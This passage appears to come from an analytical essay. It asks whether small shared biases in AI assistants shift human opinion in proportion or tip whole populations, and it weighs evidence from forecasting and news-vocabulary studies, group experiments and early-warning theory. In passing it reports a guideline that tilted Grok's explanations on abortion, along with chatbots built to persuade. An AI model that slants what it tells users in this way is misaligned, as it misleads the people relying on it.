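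Even when harm is proportional to the shift, the two forecasts differ in how much harm they predict after the bias is removed. Both expect an average shift of 9 points while the bias is active. If the company removes the bias after a year, the proportional forecaster expects the shift to fade, while the tipping forecaster expects a 10% chance of a 90-point shift that lasts until somebody pushes the population back. If that takes ten years, the tipping forecaster's expected total over the decade is 90 point-years, compared with about 9 on the proportional view.

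The number of separate populations also matters. With 100 workplaces whose thresholds are unrelated, the tipping forecaster expects about ten to jump. The average shift is again 9 points, but its standard deviation is now only 2.7. A regulator who cares about the national average could then treat the effect as proportional, whichever forecaster is right. Brook and Bradshaw make a similar point about ecology in *Worrying about global tipping points distracts from real planetary threats*, arguing that local tipping points are real but the whole planet is unlikely to tip at once. The regulator can't treat the effect as proportional if the thresholds are related, because a hundred companies that use copies of the same AI agent may all switch together.

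A growing bias is also riskier than a constant one. If the threshold doesn't move, a population that has withstood a bias of 0.02 can withstand it again. But each increase of 0.02 brings a new risk of tipping, which rises from 10% at the first step to 11% at the second, 12.5% at the third, and 50% at the ninth. A proportional forecast adds the same 9 points at every step.

Belief in a threshold can make people careless about anything below it. In a press release from the University of Oldenburg, Ian Donohue, who worked with Hillebrand on the ecological study, criticises the idea of safe limits because it implies that small pressures don't affect ecosystems at all. His team found large responses even at the lowest pressures in their data. They also noted that governments tend to set fishing quotas near the upper end of what scientists advise, so the limit becomes a target. A developer who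 decided that an assistant could safely lean by up to two points might likewise treat those two points as an allowance. But if the threshold could be anywhere, no allowance is safe, and a lean of one point carries half the risk of a lean of two.

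## Observations that should change a forecast

Forecasters can look for evidence that a threshold exists without knowing where it is, but several of the obvious measurements fit proportional effects and tipping about equally well.

### Whether AI biases reach human averages

Both expectations assume that AI biases affect what people collectively think or do. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for such an effect on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. The site combines their estimates into a community forecast, a median weighted toward recent entries.

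Spiro first asked three models (GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 1.5 Pro) 568 yes-or-no questions whose answers had become known between 2019 and 2025. All three overestimated the probability of yes, by 7 to 14 points on average. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier research.

That correlation arises partly because Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered 50% would have perfectly correlated errors, because the outcomes are the same for both. The correlation can therefore reflect shared ignorance as well as shared bias. The shared tendency to say yes is better evidence of a shared bias.

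Spiro then took 179 questions that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. For each one, he compared the last community forecast before 1 November 2022 with the first one after 1 February 2023. The community had moved slightly towards the models' forecasts, but people and models might both have been moving towards the right answer. To separate the two, Spiro fitted:

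Δ = β₀ + β₁R + β₂D

Here Δ is the change in the community forecast, R is the distance from the old forecast to the actual outcome, and D is the distance from the old forecast to the models' forecast. The estimate of β₂ was 0.023. This implies that when the models' forecast was 10 points above the community's, the community forecast moved about 0.23 points towards it, beyond any movement towards the actual outcome. The 95% confidence interval for this movement runs from −0.27 to 0.73 points, so the effect could easily be zero.

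This result should barely change a forecast. Spiro calculates that the study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated. He suggests that about 500 questions would be enough, but if the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, reaching the usual 80% would take about 1,300. None of the three models existed in February 2023, so the study tested the influence of forecasts that nobody on the site could have seen. The community was also much more accurate than any of the models and had little reason to copy them.

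A third analysis raises a problem for anyone who repeats this work, because the community's errors already resembled the models' errors before ChatGPT, with a correlation of 0.87 across five subject areas. On technology questions, both overestimated the chance of a yes by about 25 points. Spiro concludes that the models had learned existing human biases from their training data. However, five subject areas are very few. The resemblance disappeared after ChatGPT's release, but that change was not statistically significant.

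If Spiro is right, an AI system's main effect might be to stop an average from correcting itself. Comparing the average before and after people start using the system would not show this effect, so researchers would need to compare users with a similar group of people who don't use AI.

### How the response changes with adoption

If small shared biases add up in proportion, each further step in AI adoption should add about the same amount to the collective effect, whereas if they tip populations, the first steps should add little and one later step should cause a large jump. News vocabulary is convenient to study because AI models measurably overuse certain words and newspapers publish dated text in many languages.

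Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, gave GPT-4.1-mini the first halves of up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each of 34 languages, and compared its endings with the human ones. The verb "emphasize" appeared 16 times in the human English endings and 5,180 times in the model's. Verbs with this meaning were among the model's most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages.

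Juzek then tracked the 20 content words that the model most overuses in each language through real news. From 2020–2021 to 2023–2024, their frequency rose by 15.1% on average, while the frequency of comparison words that the model and people use equally often fell by 4.5%. The rise was 89% in Romanian and 26% in English. The overused words became rarer in eight languages, with the largest fall in Persian (33%).

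This is better evidence than the Metaculus study that an AI bias can reach a human aggregate, though it is only a correlation. The mix of news sites in the data changed from year to year, and Juzek couldn't correct for that. Some of the words were also becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. It seems less likely that the model picked up words already spreading in 2023, because a list made with the older GPT-3.5 Turbo was very similar.

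The study compares only two periods, and both a straight line and a curve can fit two points, so it can't show whether the response was linear. It also doesn't measure how much of the news was written with AI's help. Juzek reports yearly figures for ten languages, and they rise faster after 2022, but AI adoption also rose quickly in those years.

Suppose AI writes a share a of all news and uses a certain word k times as often as people do. The word's overall frequency then rises by a(k − 1). If k is 11, the rise is 10% when AI writes 1% of the news, 20% at 2% and 40% at 4%. The rise is proportional to adoption, but if adoption doubles every year, a graph of the word's frequency over time curves steeply upwards and could be mistaken for the start of a jump.

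A useful test would plot the effect at three or more levels of adoption. The 34 languages might provide those levels if somebody measured how much newsrooms in each language use AI. A gentle curve would still be weak evidence of tipping, since margins at German petrol stations, for example, could have risen with the square of adoption without any national jump. An effect that changed little up to some level of adoption, a lot just beyond it, and little after that would be much harder to explain without a threshold.

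### Experiments on whole groups

An ordinary randomised trial gives a biased assistant to some people, withholds it from others and compares the two groups. Opinions and habits spread, so the assistant also affects people who don't have it, and the comparison leaves out any effect the two groups share. Trials work well for drugs because one patient's pill doesn't affect another patient.

Let b be the direct effect of the assistant on a person, and g the gain. Let T be 1 for people who have the assistant and 0 for the rest. Person i's shift is:

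xᵢ = bTᵢ + g × (average shift)

If a share p of the group has the assistant, the average shift is bp/(1 − g). With b = 1, g = 0.5 and p = 0.5, the average shift is one point. People with the assistant shift by 1.5 points and people without it by 0.5, so the difference measured in the trial is one point. This is the correct value of b, but it leaves out the social multiplier, and giving the assistant to everyone would shift the group by two points.

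A cluster experiment avoids this by randomly choosing whole groups, such as companies, schools or villages, to get the assistant. The difference between groups with and without it then includes people's influence on one another, and would be two points in the example. But a larger effect on groups than on individuals shows only that the gain is positive, which is consistent with both expectations.

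A saturation experiment also varies the share of each group that gets the assistant, which is what lets it separate the expectations. In the table, the proportional group is the one just described. In the tipping group, thresholds have a mean of 0.5 and a spread of 0.30, and the assistant nudges each of its users by 0.08.

| Share of the group with the assistant | Proportional group: average shift | Tipping group: share acting |
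|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 points | 8% |
| 25% | 0.5 points | 11% |
| 50% | 1 point | 16% |
| 75% | 1.5 points | 96% |
| 100% | 2 points | 97% |

An ordinary trial inside the tipping group would greatly understate the effect of giving everyone the assistant. If half the members had it, about 20% of its users and 13% of the others would act. That difference is less than 7 points, whereas the effect of giving it to everyone is 88 points.

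The experiments on autocomplete and on persuasive chatbots randomised individuals, so they provide no evidence on either column. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* comes closer, because it varied the share of AI agents in each group. But adding artificial members to a small group differs from giving more of its human members a slightly biased tool.

Group experiments need many participants because members of a group resemble each other. If groups have m members and the correlation between two members of the same group is ρ, then n people are only about as informative as n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ) unrelated people. With 40 companies of 500 employees and a correlation of 0.05, 20,000 employees are equivalent to about 770 unrelated people. Employees also talk to friends at other companies, and it is hard to stop companies in the comparison group from using ChatGPT. Both problems make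 the groups more alike, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect.

### Similar communities that end up far apart

If a population has two stable states, similar communities exposed to the same bias may end up in different ones. Their results would then form two clusters with few communities in between, rather than the single cluster expected if the biases add up in proportion.

Researchers in other fields already use this idea. In *Tipping point detection and early warnings in climate, ecological, and human systems*, Dakos, Boulton and colleagues (2024) describe collecting many observations made under similar conditions and checking whether their distribution has more than one peak. Several peaks suggest several stable states, though the researchers warn that the seasons can also produce them.

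When communities split between two conventions, the ordinary explanation is usually that they were different kinds of community to begin with. If nearly everyone on some software teams uses one file format and nearly everyone on the rest uses another, the first teams may be data scientists and the second web developers. A split is convincing evidence of tipping only if the communities were alike beforehand or if researchers assigned people to them at random.

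The split also has to be wide enough to see. Two clusters of equal size and equal bell-shaped spread produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. Clusters at 8% and 96% would be obvious in almost any data, but clusters at 25% and 75% would merge into a single peak if measurement error and chance gave each a standard deviation of 25 points or more.

Identical populations of AI agents can end up in different states, as small groups of GPT-4o agents did in the naming game, where they earned points for matching. This is strong evidence that those populations had two stable states.

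The evidence from people gives less support to tipping. Most of the high schools that Bisin and colleagues studied were at the middle of their three possible levels of smoking. If the schools had really split between the high and low levels, almost none should have been in the middle.

A missing split is weaker evidence than a split, because every community might still be below its threshold.

### What happens when a bias is removed

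A population that has tipped keeps its new state after the cause is gone. Measuring a population before a company introduces a bias, while the bias is active, and after the company removes it would therefore help show whether the population has tipped.

A quick return would favour the proportional view, but a population that hadn't yet reached its threshold would also return. A slow return is harder to interpret. If the gain is 0.97, half of the shift remains after about 23 rounds of reactions. At one round a month, that is nearly two years, so a researcher who stopped measuring after one year might wrongly conclude that the population had tipped.

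Removal also has to be complete. If one company corrects its model while its competitors' models keep the same bias, most of the influence remains, and under the proportional view the population should return only partway. Someone who overlooked the other models could mistake this partial return for evidence that the population had tipped.

The existing evidence on reversal is indirect. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the effects of persuasive conversations had mostly faded months later. That is reassuring about individuals, but the participants' friends and coworkers had not had the same conversation, so nobody around them was reinforcing the new opinion.

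Juzek cites earlier research suggesting that the most conspicuous AI words may decline after they attract public attention, while less famous ones continue to rise. People can apparently abandon a word that AI made popular, but the cause may be that writers want to avoid sounding like ChatGPT, or that developers changed their models. We would also expect vocabulary shifts to reverse easily anyway, because people gain little from using the same adjectives as everybody else.

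Companies could easily provide better evidence, because they know exactly when they change a model or its instructions. X, for example, could delete the guideline that tilted Grok's explanations on abortion. But when an update changes many things at once, it is difficult to separate their effects, which is why the drops in diversity in WildChat remain hard to explain.

### Warning signs near a threshold

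A system may show signs that it is near a threshold before it crosses it. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues explain the theory in their 2009 review, *Early-warning signals for critical transitions*. Near a threshold, the forces that pull a system back after a disturbance weaken, so it recovers more slowly, an effect called critical slowing down.

To see what else follows, let yₙ be the distance of a system from its resting point at step n, and suppose random shocks of typical size σ keep disturbing it:

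yₙ₊₁ = ayₙ + σεₙ

The number a is the share of a disturbance that is still there one step later, and εₙ is a random number with a variance of 1. Once the system has been running for a while, its variance V must satisfy V = a²V + σ², which gives:

V = σ²/(1 − a²)

As a approaches 1, the system recovers more slowly, its swings grow, and each value becomes more like the one before (rising autocorrelation). In the linear model of social influence, a is the gain.

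| Gain | Rounds needed to lose half of a disturbance | Typical swing, as a multiple of one shock |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 2.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 7.1 |

*Slowing down as an early warning signal for abrupt climate change* (Dakos, Scheffer and colleagues, 2008) tested the idea on eight sudden changes in the ancient climate. According to Scheffer and colleagues, autocorrelation rose before all eight. The 2024 review by Dakos, Boulton and colleagues found that the warning signs had performed well in most published case studies, which came from many fields.

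The signs are evidence that a population has become very sensitive, but they don't show that it can tip. A population whose gain is fixed at 0.99 would show all of them, even though it responds to a bias in proportion and can never tip. Scheffer and colleagues point out that the same signs may also appear, less strongly, near thresholds where the change is steep but not a jump.

*Early warning of critical transitions* (Sanders, Kuehn and colleagues, 2026) looks for a way to tell the two cases apart in advance. They describe a system near its resting point by:

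du/dt = μu + su³

Here u is the distance from the resting point. The first term pulls the system back while μ is negative, and the threshold is where μ reaches zero. If s is negative, the second term also pulls the system back, and a new state grows gradually out of the old one after the threshold. If s is positive, the second term pushes the system away from the resting point, and the system can jump.

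With μ = −1 and s = 1, the push cancels the pull at a distance of 1, so a disturbance of 0.9 dies away and one of 1.1 grows. But at a distance of 0.1 the push is only 1% as strong as the pull, so small fluctuations look almost the same whether s is positive or negative. At 0.5 the push is 25% as strong, and the difference begins to show.

Sanders and colleagues have tested their method of estimating s only on simulations, where the underlying equations were known. They could identify its sign more reliably when the records were longer, the random shocks were stronger and the system was closer to its threshold. Stronger shocks and being closer to the threshold also make it more likely that a chance shock sets off the jump before the analysis is finished.

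### False alarms and missed alarms

The warning signs, rising variance and autocorrelation, can appear even when nothing is pushing a population towards a threshold. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated animal populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They kept conditions constant, but 266 populations still collapsed by chance. Variance and autocorrelation were more likely to be rising just before these collapses than in the simulations as a whole. To die out by chance, a population has to move in the same direction several times in quick succession, which looks like slow recovery.

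In a Californian trial, the prosecution argued that a random person had less than a one in 12 million chance of matching a witness's description. But in a city of millions, several innocent people might match. Researchers risk the same mistake if they study only systems that they know collapsed. Many published case studies began with a known collapse, so their encouraging record is weaker evidence than it seems. Studying only the AI-assisted fashions that took off would create the same problem.

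Boettiger and Hastings recommend experiments with many copies of a system, so that researchers also see the copies that didn't collapse. A more specific method, which fitted a model of an approaching threshold to the data, gave no false alarms in the 266 cases, but they don't claim it is immune to the error. In a separate 2012 paper, *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions*, they found that the error rates of common indicators "can be quite severe" even under favourable assumptions.

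Stable systems can also show signs of an approaching tipping point if influence runs mostly one way. Troude, Lera and colleagues (2024), in *Illusions of Criticality*, show this mathematically and argue that recordings of brain activity during epileptic seizures fit the pattern. Suppose a few popular accounts influence many followers, who don't influence them back. Each round, any shift among the popular accounts halves, while the followers keep half of their own shift and add five times that of the popular accounts. A small shift among the popular accounts then causes a larger one among the followers before both fade.

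A one-point shift among the popular accounts then leaves the followers 5 points from where they started after one round, 5 after two, 3.75 after three and only 0.1 after ten. Anyone watching the followers would see a sudden swing, although the system was never close to instability. On social media, popular accounts influence their followers far more than their followers influence them, so such false alarms seem likely there.

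The absence of warning signs is no more reliable a guide than their presence. In systems with several interacting parts, the usual signs may appear only very close to the threshold, even when the tipping mechanism stays the same, according to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026). By then there may be too little time to react.

Ordinary opinion polls would probably miss them too. Suppose true average support for a policy swings by about 0.5 percentage points and has a week-to-week autocorrelation of 0.9. A weekly poll of 1,000 people adds a random error of about 1.6 points. The published results would then have an autocorrelation of about 0.08, and even a large change in the true autocorrelation would be hard to see. Data on behaviour, such as daily downloads or the formats of new files, would be much more precise.

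Scheffer and colleagues describe the more direct method of disturbing a system slightly and timing its recovery. The disturbance could be a short service outage or a brief, harmless change to an assistant's suggestions. If recovery from the same disturbance took longer each year, that would be better evidence than a rise in variance, which larger shocks could also cause.

### Updating from a 10% prior

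For most subjects, the only observation is that nothing abrupt has happened yet. This is weak evidence against a future jump, since the population with a spread of 0.25 also responded smoothly until just before it jumped.

A smooth record lowers the probability of tipping more when it covers more of the plausible range of shared biases. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% probability that a population would tip somewhere within that range, with every point equally likely. If the record covers a tenth of the range, a population that can tip had a 90% chance of staying smooth, so the probability of tipping falls only to about 9%. It falls to about 5% if the record covers half the range, and to about 2% if it covers four-fifths.

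Other observations are more informative. Let L₁ be the probability of an observation if tipping is possible and L₀ its probability if it is not. Starting from 10%, the new probability of tipping is:

0.1L₁/(0.1L₁ + 0.9L₀)

Suppose a company removes a bias and the population quickly returns to where it was. A reasonable guess is that this has a 0.4 chance of happening if tipping is possible, since the population may have stayed below its threshold, and a 0.9 chance if it is not. Starting from a 10% probability that tipping is possible, Bayes' rule gives a new probability of 0.04/(0.04 + 0.81), or about 5%. If the population does not return quickly, the same guesses raise the probability to 40%.

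If similar communities split into two distinct outcomes, and the chance of such a split is 0.5 if tipping is possible and 0.05 if it is not, the formula puts the probability that tipping is possible at 0.05/(0.05 + 0.045), or about 53%. This large increase depends heavily on the 0.05 chance of a split without tipping. If hidden differences between communities would produce such a split 20% of the time, the probability rises only to about 22%. Researchers who want to persuade a sceptic should therefore spend most of their effort showing that the communities really were alike.

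A forecaster who saw both a split and a quick return should give a probability below the 33% that comes from multiplying the two likelihood ratios. Multiplying them treats the two observations as independent, but if the communities at both extremes quickly returned to a common level, the split can't have been a lasting one.

The table applies the same formula to the other observations. Apart from the cases already worked out, the probabilities come from rough judgements about likelihood ratios.

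| Observation | Favours | Strength | Probability of tipping, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI bias shows up in a human average | Neither | None | 10% |
| Smooth response over a tenth of the plausible range of biases | Proportional | Weak | 9% |
| Smooth response over four-fifths of that range | Proportional | Strong | 2% |
| Response steepens gradually as adoption rises | Tipping | Weak | 14% |
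| Whole groups shift more than individuals do | Tipping | Very weak | 12% |
| Groups repeatedly jump at about the same level of exposure | Tipping | Strong | 53% |
| Similar communities split into two outcomes | Tipping | Strong if they began alike | 53% |
| Similar communities don't split | Proportional | Moderate | 6% |
| Shift reverses quickly after the bias is removed | Proportional | Moderate | 5% |
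| Shift doesn't reverse quickly after every source of the bias is gone | Tipping | Fairly strong | 40% |
| Variance rises and recovery slows | Tipping | Weak | 14% |
| No warning signs | Proportional | Very weak | 9% |
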